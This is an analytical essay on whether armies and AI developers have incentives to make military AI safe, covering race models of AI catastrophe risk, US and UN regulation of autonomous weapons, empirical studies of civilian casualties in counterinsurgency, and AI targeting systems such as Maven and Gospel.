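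An unwanted war, or losing control of a powerful AI system, would hurt the army responsible as well as others. Each side therefore has some direct incentive to avoid such a disaster, but it still ignores the part of the loss that falls on others. Two economic models from autumn 2026 describe this problem among companies racing to build advanced AI.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, imagines several identical companies that each decide how much of their computing power to use to make their models more capable. Moving faster leaves less time to learn about safety. As in the model by Jensen and colleagues, being ahead helps a company win a prize, and a disaster harms every competitor. With three companies, each therefore takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

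Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, before a company would accept it. If one rule bound all three companies, a cut of 0.25 percentage points would be enough. A racing company demands about 8.3 points, of which 0.25 come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the others' losses and 7.5 from the wish to win.

In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6%. Gan assumes the 75% based on a forecasting group's scenario, so the difference between the two percentages is more informative than their absolute values. If Gan assumes 25% instead, the common rule reduces the chance to about 4%.

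The gap comes from both the race for the prize and the companies' disregard for each other's losses. If each company counted the danger from its own research in full but still raced for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. If the prize didn't depend on speed, the chance would be 12%, even though each company would still ignore the others' losses. Which cause matters more depends on the level of danger, and in the 25% scenario the disregard explains slightly more than the race on average. For armies, this suggests that a commander who fully understood the danger might still hurry if winning mattered enough.

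Extra safety work helps less than one would expect. In Gan's model, when every company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the companies race faster in response. Restraint by one company also achieves little. If one slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

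Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. Their model has two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company is above it. "Racing" means going at full speed all the time, while "pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does. The outcome depends on a measure of the disaster risk from racing, which they call the effective hazard, and on two cutoffs:

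- Lower cutoff: (1 − *g*)(α − β)
- Upper cutoff: (1 − *g*)α

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. In one example *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is below 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible, because either company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can last, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Above 1, racing all the time no longer makes sense for both, because a company in the lead would gain from a short pause even against a rival that never slows down.

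This counts against the second position for the largest dangers. Two selfish rivals can restrain each other without law or outside pressure if the disaster they share is likely enough and each can see what the other is doing. When companies can hide their newest systems for a while, this restraint survives at moderate levels of risk only if that period is short. Armies hide more than companies do, so the secrecy that Sullivan describes could also prevent rivals from trusting each other to slow down.

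An older model shows that people can take too much risk even when they bear the loss themselves. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulated a population of developers who copy the most successful strategy. In a short race where skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, everyone gains from the extra speed if doing so leads to disaster less than a third of the time. If the risk is above about 78%, careful developers win out. In between, the careless take over, even though everyone would be better off being careful. In the basic version the disaster strikes only the developer who skipped the safety work, but the result was the same when rivals shared it. Scharre similarly warned in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that countries rushing to deploy unsafe AI could endanger themselves as much as their opponents.

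All three models describe developers in a race, and none includes fighting. Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Armies would probably hurry more than companies, because a country that loses a war may lose territory or its government, while a company that comes second loses money.

Gan's common rule is best for the companies, but it leaves out losses to everyone else. Two armies could similarly agree to avoid a war that neither wants and still do nothing for the civilians on the road.

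## The view that law, allies and commanders' own interests fill the gap

The third position holds that other people can punish failures that an enemy may have no reason to exploit, such as a strike on a civilian car or a shot across a border. Lawyers can block a weapon, legislators can restrict it, and allies can close their bases to the army that uses it. In the model of divided effort, these people raise *r*, the direct reward for work that the enemy doesn't encourage.

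Michael Horowitz leans towards this view on human control. He told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he was not so worried about changes to the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. Yet he sees an opportunity for Congress to write into law that people make the decision to use force. Many advocates of new rules go further and say the present ones are inadequate. They think law could fill the gap, but not that it already does.

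A penalty matters to an army only if someone is likely to impose it. A simple way to write this is:

*r* = *m* + *q*·*L*

Here *m* is the army's own motive, such as a commander's wish to stay in control. *L* is the penalty that one unit of effort would avert if outsiders punished every failure, and *q* is the chance that they punish a given failure. Suppose *m* is 0.5 and *L* is 5. In the earlier example with harmful spillover, keeping *s* at 1 required a direct reward of 1.25, which rose to 1.75 when the enemy became twice as dangerous. The chance of punishment would therefore have to rise from 15% to 25%. A fiercer war probably lowers that chance, because investigators can't reach the wreckage and governments have other priorities.

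### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that develop or buy a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

For the example drone, a legal reviewer would have to ask whether it can tell a military truck from a family car well enough to obey the ban on attacking civilians. If it can't, the reviewer could reject the drone or restrict it to roads without civilian traffic. The restriction costs less than a redesign, so a review might protect civilians without changing the software. That protection would then depend on commanders respecting the restriction when the best targets are on a busy road.

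The legal review depends on the quality of the tests behind it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that engineers who keep adjusting a system to do well at one test site can make it worse elsewhere, even in places that its training covered. They also say that current certification procedures, which were developed for conventional weapons, offer few standards for AI. Software also changes quickly. If Ukraine retrains a classifier to recognise striped trucks, the earlier test results may not hold for the new version, and a lawyer may not have time to review every new version.

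The main weakness is secrecy, because each state reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the result. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell whether a review changed a design. There is also little threat of punishment afterwards, since war crimes law mainly covers deliberate or reckless attacks and there may be nobody to prosecute for a software error that no one expected.

### Directive 3000.09

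The U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The department says the directive is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Such failures can happen without an enemy causing them, so the directive addresses some of the problems that adversarial pressure may miss.

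Designers must let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. In a letter to the defence secretary, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that the other safeguards ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, allow for termination and withstand enemy manipulation (Gallego 2026). The geographical limit would help with the drone that fires across a border. Operators would find it harder to terminate a weapon whose radio link had been cut to escape jamming.

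The directive seems to have influenced what the Pentagon was willing to build. The legal website Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders read the original version as, in effect, a barrier to developing autonomous systems. This is evidence that a rule can restrain a military even without pressure from an enemy. It is weaker evidence that the rule makes finished weapons safer, because these leaders apparently responded by avoiding autonomy.

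Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides. The 2023 text also replaced "shall", which signals a legal duty, with "will". A Pentagon official said the change was only a matter of house style.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive also has gaps in its scope, because it excludes cyber capabilities, mines and autonomous systems that are not weapons. This matters for decision-support systems, which propose targets, assessments or courses of action to the people who decide. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that officials still apply the directive's definition to the drone or missile, although software increasingly determines what to strike. It recommends that the definition also cover that software.

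A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always "in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive doesn't require this, since it regulates autonomous weapons without banning them.

A government can also rewrite its own directive. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

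The memorandum could lead to looser or stricter rules. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and says that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that the system pursues given objectives. A drone that had learned to seek roadside vehicles would fail that requirement even if no enemy noticed. The memorandum gives no way to measure steerability, so the requirement largely depends on the standard testing methods that officials had 120 days to submit.

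### Congress and the courts

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June as part of the defence act for fiscal 2027. The draft would turn the directive's review process into law, which is harder to change than a directive, and say more about what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets.

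Armies often fail to notice a mistake or trace it to the software. One provision would help by requiring the Pentagon to keep a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Together with the targeting records, the repository could show that a drone kept diving at whatever stood beside a road. A drone that transmits nothing and destroys itself would still leave little to record.

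The draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to show that systems work against "adaptive adversaries" in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, even as the draft adds to its safety work.

In June the draft had yet to reach the Senate floor, and Liang thought its path through Congress was uncertain. The House committee's version has less detail and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy would be out of date within six months, and that legislators also have to consider what adversaries will bring to battle. The proposals are evidence that legislators care about these failures, but a bill doesn't change a weapon's design until it passes and someone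 enforces it.

Courts are a weaker check. American law bars claims for damages arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime, and the government can invoke state secrets in other cases. A judgment might also come years after a strike, when the army had already replaced the software, and could then at most make the next developer more careful.

### Allies

An ally can act faster than a court. An army that fights far from home needs airfields, ports and permission to cross other countries' airspace, and often relies on its partners' intelligence. Gallego warns that friendly fire or civilian harm by an autonomous weapon could lead a host country to restrict or revoke American access. In the formula, *L* could be very large, because access to an airfield is worth far more than a $6,000 drone.

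He adds that an enemy might trigger such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. An enemy may gain little from a civilian's death itself, but it gains a lot if the death leads the ally to force American troops out of a base. The ally's anger therefore gives the enemy a reason to look for failures that harm civilians, and the army then has to fix them for the same reason it fixes a weakness to decoys. In that case, the allied pressure described by the third position would make part of the first position true.

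Gallego warned of a possibility, and he names no country that has closed a base over an AI weapon. He asked the Pentagon whether it had assessed the danger and how often it briefs allies about autonomous weapons in their territory. Those briefings matter because an ally can't object to a system it doesn't know about. An ally that depends on American protection may also keep quiet, and few allies are likely to defend civilians in an enemy country as firmly as their own.

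Allies haven't agreed on what to demand, either. Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulas for AI targeting, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. One is the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". A developer selling to several of these countries might build to the strictest formula or find wording loose enough to satisfy them all.

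### The United Nations talks

International rules could make the penalty depend less on each ally's attitude at the time. The main forum for such rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons.

States agreed to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but not to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 on the draft, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The Swiss chair of the conference called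 the outcome a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that favours new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

Most governments want more than this. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that in October 163 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for countries to move to negotiations. Five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member such as the United States or Russia can block a treaty. Its members last adopted a protocol in 2003. Some observers want to move the talks elsewhere, which would avoid the veto, but a treaty wouldn't bind countries that refused to join.

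One proposed ban would apply directly to weapons with wrongly learned goals. In August the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The drone that seeks roadside vehicles is such a weapon, but its operators believe they can predict what it will do, so they would have no reason to think they were breaking the ban until it hit the wrong vehicle. The ban would probably work better against systems that their makers already know to be erratic.

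The ICRC considered an earlier draft from the expert group a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are less satisfied with diplomatic definitions, because one influential version covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which excludes most weapons in use. They would instead apply extra oversight to any system that depends on machine learning in a way that creates risks, such as misidentifying targets or degrading in unfamiliar places, and that helps to choose targets or apply force, even if it only provides advice. These criteria would cover both the example drone and much of the software that supports human decisions.

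### Agreements between rivals

Rivals have a stronger reason to cooperate on preventing accidental war, because both would suffer from it. They could start with a hotline like the one the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. If a drone fired across a border by mistake, the government that owned it could call the other and explain. The call might prevent a war, but it wouldn't fix the fault that made the drone fire. A reliable hotline could even make the army slightly less eager to fix it.

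Arms control gives each side something to lose, because a side that breaks an agreement can no longer count on the other's restraint. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear agreements between enemies limited warheads and eliminated whole classes of weapon. This is clear evidence that an agreement can change what armies possess. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, want AI researchers to help diplomats reach similar agreements on military AI. They argue that diplomats cannot define the new dangers or build the tools to check compliance by themselves.

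They acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make this harder. Private companies lead its development, small laboratories can make advances, and the technology changes faster than governments negotiate. Even the nuclear example has weakened, because New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

Verification is the hardest part. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, and experts on both sides could check the reading against an objective standard. No comparable measurement can show how an AI model will behave in a crisis. Researchers are trying to work out from a model's internal structure how it reaches its outputs, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods don't yet give evidence that experts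 would generally accept as conclusive.

Inspectors could still check some physical features, such as whether a drone has an antenna for receiving an order to call it off, but they couldn't tell from the antenna whether the software would carry out the order. They could test the software in simulated crises, but the results would cover only those simulations, and the owner could load a different version after they left. The owner would also have to show a rival how its weapon makes decisions, which would help the rival find weaknesses to exploit in a war.

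Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control. Another option they point to is confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without agreed limits. For example, two armies could tell each other how they test drones that patrol a shared border. Neither would have to hand over its software, but each would have to trust the other's account of the results.

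## Whether harming civilians costs an army anything

Killing civilians might hurt an army even if no court, legislature or ally punished it. Relatives of the dead may join the enemy, and neighbours may stop telling soldiers where the roadside bombs are. If these losses are large, a drone that hits family cars is a military failure, and commanders have their own reasons to fix it. In the model of divided effort, *r* would then be large even without a law. The second position holds only if the losses are small or armies don't notice them.

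Most research on whether harming civilians hurts the army responsible covers counterinsurgency, where a government and its allies fight rebels who live among the population. Soldiers use more force where rebels are strong, so places where soldiers kill more civilians would also have more rebel attacks, even if neither caused the other. The best studies therefore look at killings that happened more or less by chance.

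### Iraq and Afghanistan

Condra and Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame* (2012) tracked Iraq's 104 districts weekly from February 2004 to February 2009. It took civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit group that gathers them from news reports, hospitals and morgues, and about 169,000 insurgent attacks from the records of the American-led Coalition. Whether a stray bullet kills someone depends on chance, such as how it ricochets and who is walking past the window. The data fit this idea. Coalition killings of civilians in a district one week barely predicted those the next week, with a correlation of 0.04, compared with 0.95 for insurgent attacks.

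Their main equation relates changes in attacks to earlier changes in killings:

*aₜ* − *aₜ₋₁* = β(*cₜ₋₁* − *cₜ₋₂*) + γ(*nₜ₋₁* − *nₜ₋₂*) + controls

Here *a* is the number of attacks per 100,000 people in week *t*, *c* is the number of civilians killed by the Coalition, and *n* is the number killed by insurgents while attacking military or government targets. Using changes removes the effect of anything about a district that stays the same, such as long-standing hostility to the Americans. β was positive and γ negative, so attacks rose after the Coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. Condra and Shapiro also found that later killings did not predict earlier attacks, which makes it less likely that a hidden trend drove both.

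The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A typical Coalition incident killed two civilians, and the average district had about 277,000 people. With the estimated β of 0.0027, such an incident would lead to about 0.015 extra attacks the following week. Condra and Shapiro then compared weeks in districts with similar recent histories of violence and found 0.9 extra attacks, about sixty times as many. The average district had roughly six attacks a week, so an increase of 0.9 would be noticeable, while 0.015 would be trivial. The two methods use different samples, but that may not explain such a wide gap.

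The reaction occurred only in the more urban districts. Condra and Shapiro think this is because people in a city see insurgents at work and can report them fairly safely, and one good tip may lead to a raid that weakens a local group for weeks. After the Coalition kills civilians, fewer people report insurgents. Shootings and roadside bombs, which a tip can prevent, became more frequent, while rocket and mortar attacks became rarer. If people had simply wanted revenge, rocket attacks would presumably have risen too.

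Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, used newly declassified military records of tips, which were still secret in 2012. As expected, coalition forces in Iraq received fewer tips after government forces accidentally killed civilians and more after insurgents did. Wright, Condra and colleagues, in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, found that Afghans also responded to insurgent violence by giving intelligence to the security forces.

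Condra and Shapiro had already studied Afghanistan in 2010 with Joseph Felter, a US Army colonel, and Radha Iyengar. According to RFE/RL, Shapiro said the results meant that avoiding two incidents that harmed civilians in an average-sized district would prevent one attack over the next six weeks. In Helmand Province, he said, avoiding ten would prevent six attacks and one American casualty.

Shapiro argued that restraint saves soldiers' lives, and these numbers support that. They also suggest that the benefit of avoiding any one incident is modest. If ten incidents lead to one American casualty, avoiding one incident prevents a tenth of a casualty on average. A commander who thought that holding fire gave a patrol more than a one-in-ten chance of a casualty would still shoot, unless he had other reasons not to. The benefit also goes to whoever patrols the district in the following weeks,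 who may have no connection to the pilot who held fire.

Senior officials nevertheless took seriously the damage that harming civilians could do to their own side. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, told Congress in 2009 that civilian casualties were doing "enormous harm" in Afghanistan. In a new edition of their rule book that September, the Taliban told fighters to do their utmost to avoid killing civilians in suicide attacks.

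### Bombing in Vietnam

Harming civilians in Vietnam hurt the United States' own war effort in a way that many of its commanders did not recognise. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) covers more than 10,000 hamlets in South Vietnam during the second half of 1969. American officers who lived in the districts regularly filled in questionnaires about each hamlet. The military used their answers to rate hamlets on a five-point scale, from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Kocher and colleagues used pilots' reports to find where the bombs fell, and counted a hamlet as bombed if an air attack came within two kilometres of its centre.

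American aircraft bombed hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as those under full government control, so simply comparing bombed hamlets with the rest would be misleading. Kocher and colleagues instead took hamlets with the same control rating in July and compared the December ratings of those bombed in September with the ratings of those that weren't. Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74% of the bombed ones were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51% of the others.

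The Americans may have bombed places where the government was already losing, so Kocher and colleagues also held constant how strong the Viet Cong were in the surrounding district and whether they were gaining ground there. The result held under this and several other methods of separating cause from coincidence. The ratings may still not have captured everything that led commanders to choose one hamlet over another.

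Dell and Querubin (2018) found a better source of chance in the rounded scores of an algorithm that American planners used to help target air strikes. Two hamlets with scores of, say, 2.49 and 2.51 would be almost identical, but rounding would put them in different classes and make one more likely to be bombed. Any later difference between them would probably be due to the bombing. They found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. They also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on firepower in one region, while the Marines worked more closely with villagers in the other. The Army's approach plausibly led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the Americans.

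So bombing damaged the American cause, yet it continued for years. Kocher and colleagues quote an army general who said that blasting villages would drive peasants into refugee camps and leave the guerrillas without support: "No villages, no guerrillas: simple". The American government had evidence against this in its records, but different agencies kept the data on bombing and on control of the hamlets, and the studies that combined them came decades later. The army therefore probably did not trace the loss to the bombing, which is the fourth condition for a correction. By the time of the war in Afghanistan, some generals had accepted that harming civilians damaged their own cause. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force there, made reducing civilian casualties a major part of his strategy.

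### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall (2009) reached the opposite result in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks*. He studied Russian artillery fire on villages in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people. Gunners at the Shali base followed a doctrine of firing at random times and for varying periods to make it dangerous for insurgents to move around. At the other base, Khankala, drunken soldiers and accidents caused most of the shelling. As evidence for this, Lyall cites prosecutions of soldiers and testimony from officers and villagers.

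He matched each of 159 strikes with a similar village that the Russians had not shelled at that time, and counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after. The average fell from 2.11 attacks to 1.50 in the shelled villages, and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the comparison villages. The decline in the shelled villages was larger by 0.51 attacks, or 24% of their starting average. Attacks did not increase in neighbouring villages, so the insurgents do not seem to have moved their attacks there.

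*The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, doubts that this kind of artillery fire is ever truly random. Lyall had tested for this and found that a village's size, altitude or poverty predicted whether the Russians would shell it barely better than a coin toss. He had also matched villages on earlier insurgent attacks and Russian raids, in case the gunners favoured trouble spots. But such tests cannot rule out that the gunners knew something about a village that is missing from the data.

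Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about who wins a war from results that cover only 90 days. He also can't say whether trying to win civilians over would have reduced attacks more, because the Russians didn't try it. But the study seriously weakens the case for expecting armies' self-interest to protect civilians. Campaigners often argue that indiscriminate violence doesn't work, and Lyall thinks this will be untrue in at least some wars.

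### Why the results differ

Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and colleagues looked at who controlled a hamlet. Kocher and colleagues point out that a village may have few attacks because insurgents hold it so firmly that they don't need to fight there. This could reconcile the findings from Chechnya and Vietnam, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Condra and Shapiro also counted attacks and found an increase.

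The insurgents' organisation may matter more. Chechen groups mostly recruited and fought around their own villages, so frightened neighbours could press them to stop. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and support from outside the area, and villagers had much less influence over them.

Zhukov (2023) argues, using data from Chechnya and many other countries, that the effect depends on the amount of violence. Some government violence provokes more rebellion. Above a threshold, where the government kills and destroys faster than the rebels can replace their losses, civilians decide that supporting the rebels is more dangerous than supporting the government, even if the government is causing most of the suffering. The extremely heavy American bombing of Vietnam still backfired, probably because the Viet Cong could replace losses with help from North Vietnam, which made the threshold very high.

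If Zhukov is right, an army well below the threshold gains by killing fewer civilians, but one just below it might gain more by killing enough to cross it. The armies already doing civilians the most harm would then have the least self-interested reason to spare them.

### Human shields and provocation

Lyall notes that insurgents sometimes attack in areas they don't yet control, hoping the army will overreact, kill civilians and drive the population to their side. An army with accurate weapons and patient commanders is harder to provoke, so this tactic gives armies a reason to adopt safer systems.

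Human shields have a less predictable effect. Suppose the enemy puts civilians on its trucks to stop the example drone from attacking. The army gains *V* from destroying a truck and expects each civilian death to cost it *C*. With *n* civilians on board, it attacks only if:

*V* > *n*·*C*

If *V* is 3 and *C* is 1, two passengers won't protect the truck, but four will. An army that doesn't care about civilians has a *C* of zero, and no number of passengers will stop it. An enemy that uses human shields is therefore exploiting the army's restraint. A drone that always recognised and spared civilians would give the enemy an easy and reliable way to protect its trucks.

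The army could keep civilians safer by following the truck until they got off, or by using a warhead just large enough to disable the engine. It could also tell the drone to attack anyway, which is easier and works at once. International law forbids the use of human shields, but it also requires the attacker to keep taking into account the people the enemy hides behind. An army under pressure may be tempted to give their safety less weight. Reynolds (2005), writing in the *Air Force Law Review*, called effective targeting the most decisive part of warfare after the decision to fight. An army that shares this view will not easily accept a rule that lets the enemy use civilians to protect its most valuable targets.

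An army's incentive to make a drone careful around civilians depends on what the enemy wants. If the enemy wants a truck carrying civilians to survive, it gains from a drone that spares them, which gives the army a reason to make the drone less careful. The army has the opposite incentive if the enemy wants pictures of dead passengers, because a careless drone would supply them. The same group may want both, and the army can't always tell which aim it is facing.

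An enemy can also put civilians at risk without using them as shields so obviously. Dell and Querubin, summarizing their research in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, say that insurgents have responded to air power by mixing more closely with civilians. A drone with the same error rate would then hit more civilians, because more of the vehicles around its targets would be civilian. The army would have to improve its target recognition just to keep civilian deaths from rising.

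### Harm that people see and blame on the army

Propaganda depends on deaths that people hear about and blame on the army. Let *H* be the number of incidents in which the army harms civilians, *v* the share that people see and attribute to it, and *L* the loss from each of those. The total cost to the army is then:

*H*·*v*·*L*

Suppose an army harms civilians in ten incidents, people trace half of them to the army, and each of those leads to 0.9 extra attacks on it. The army then suffers 4.5 extra attacks. It can prevent 2.25 of them by halving the number of incidents. It can prevent just as many by halving the share that people trace to it, for example by flying unmarked drones, classifying the records or denying responsibility. Both options benefit the army equally, so it will tend to choose whichever is easier, although only reducing the number of incidents helps civilians.

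*Disappearing the Dead* (2004), a study of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq from the Project on Defense Alternatives, provides some evidence of this temptation. It cites a poll taken after the invasion of Iraq, in which majorities in 13 of 21 countries thought the United States had not tried hard enough to limit casualties. The study concludes that such reactions give the United States a reason to keep casualties very low, and also help motivate its efforts to influence what the public sees.

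Armies also compete over who is blamed for civilian harm. In *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (2014), Condra and Shapiro recommend publicising the harm that insurgents do, because this can reduce support for them. The advice is reasonable when the claims are true, but it also lets an army improve its position by talking about the enemy's victims while doing nothing about its own.

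The Iraqi data can't show how much an army would gain by hiding its killings. Iraq Body Count records only reported deaths, so the study measures the reaction to visible harm. Killings with no known perpetrator were followed by fewer attacks, but most of these were probably murders by armed groups trying to intimidate people. The reaction to a Coalition killing that nobody could trace might be quite different.

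Hiding civilian harm is also difficult in a counterinsurgency, because the people who stop giving tips are the victims' neighbours, who often know who fired. An official denial may persuade a newspaper abroad, but it is less likely to persuade someone who watched a patrol shoot at a car. To avoid visible harm in that kind of war, an army largely has to avoid harming civilians at all.

An army that expects false accusations has a reason to keep footage of its strikes. Its engineers could use the same footage to find real mistakes, provided the drone sends it back before hitting the target.

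### Wars between states

All these results come from wars in which soldiers fought insurgents among civilians, and the information argument depends on that. Condra and Shapiro say the government's side in Iraq had overwhelming military power and mainly lacked knowledge of where the insurgents were. They expect the relationship could be very different in wars where insurgents are short of recruits. In Afghanistan, the number of recruits seemed to limit the insurgents more than tips from civilians did, and civilians punished insurgents less for the deaths they caused.

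In a war between two states, much of this mechanism disappears. The enemy's soldiers wear uniforms, and satellites and drones find many of them without help from residents. The enemy can conscript people whether or not they are angry. The attacker gets no tips from people living 500 kilometres behind the front and sends no patrols there, so hitting their apartment block with a missile doesn't lose it their help or put its patrols at greater risk.

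Kocher and colleagues also describe arguments that killing civilians makes their society fight harder or leads the enemy to retaliate in kind. These effects may be large, but they appear slowly and fall on the country as a whole, so the unit that fired the missile has little reason to consider them. They are also hard to measure, because states often target civilians when a war is already going badly, which makes it difficult to tell whether the killing contributed to the defeat. Kocher and colleagues cite Alexander Downes's finding that long wars of attrition drive states to target civilians. This is evidence against the first position, since it takes a capable enemy to make a war long and its losses heavy.

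The location of the road also affects how much an army loses by hitting civilians. If the example drone hunts trucks in occupied territory that its own government wants back, the drivers of the other cars are that government's citizens. Some of them may be reporting where the enemy keeps its fuel, and the army could lose that help by hitting their neighbours. If the road is in the enemy's own country, few residents would have helped the attacker anyway. The army would therefore have a much stronger military reason to fix the same drone's mistakes in the occupied territory.

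## Civilian protection as AI targeting spread

An army can have good military reasons to spare civilians and still not act on them. In Gaza, Somalia and Iran, armed forces used AI to help choose targets, and journalists and official investigators have tried to establish how this affected civilians. Most of the AI was decision support, so people still decided whether to attack. There is little public evidence that enemies interfered with the software. It was mainly commanders who put pressure on it, because they wanted more targets more quickly.

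### How Maven proposes a target

The Pentagon set up Project Maven to speed up targeting. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes its two main parts. One is a set of algorithms that recognise objects in images and video, which contractors trained on footage from drones and other sensors. The other is the Maven Smart System, a program from the data company Palantir that brings the results together on one screen. In outline, the process has five steps:

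1. Drones, satellites and radar send in data, and analysts add written intelligence.
2. Algorithms search the images for people, vehicles and buildings that may be military.
3. The Maven Smart System combines these detections with other intelligence, such as records of how a person or vehicle usually moves.
4. The system proposes targets, locates them and ranks them. It reportedly even evaluates whether an attack would be legal, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute.
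5. Officers choose among the proposals and plan the strikes in the same program. This takes minutes instead of hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

An enemy's decoys and camouflage mostly test the second step, and do much less to test whether old intelligence added at the third step is still true.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts. Airwars reports that accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts, where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. Newer versions may be more accurate. Maven's main advantage is speed. The head of the agency that ran it said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and that 20 people using it had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting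 cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people divided up 1,000 decisions an hour to check, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

Errors can also build up from one step to the next, as Khlaaf points out in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. She describes targeting as a chain of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If three steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

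Even a correct detection can lead to a bad strike. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

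An army may be unable to trace such a death to the software. Airwars asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, about the 2024 strike in Iraq that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The command first said there was no indication that AI had played any part, then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes that its chief technology officer had described as AI-assisted.

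### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used two well-known targeting systems in Gaza. Gospel mainly proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender proposes people. The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged using Gospel to produce targets quickly. Airwars reports that Israeli officers compared Gospel to a "mass assassination factory" because it was so fast.

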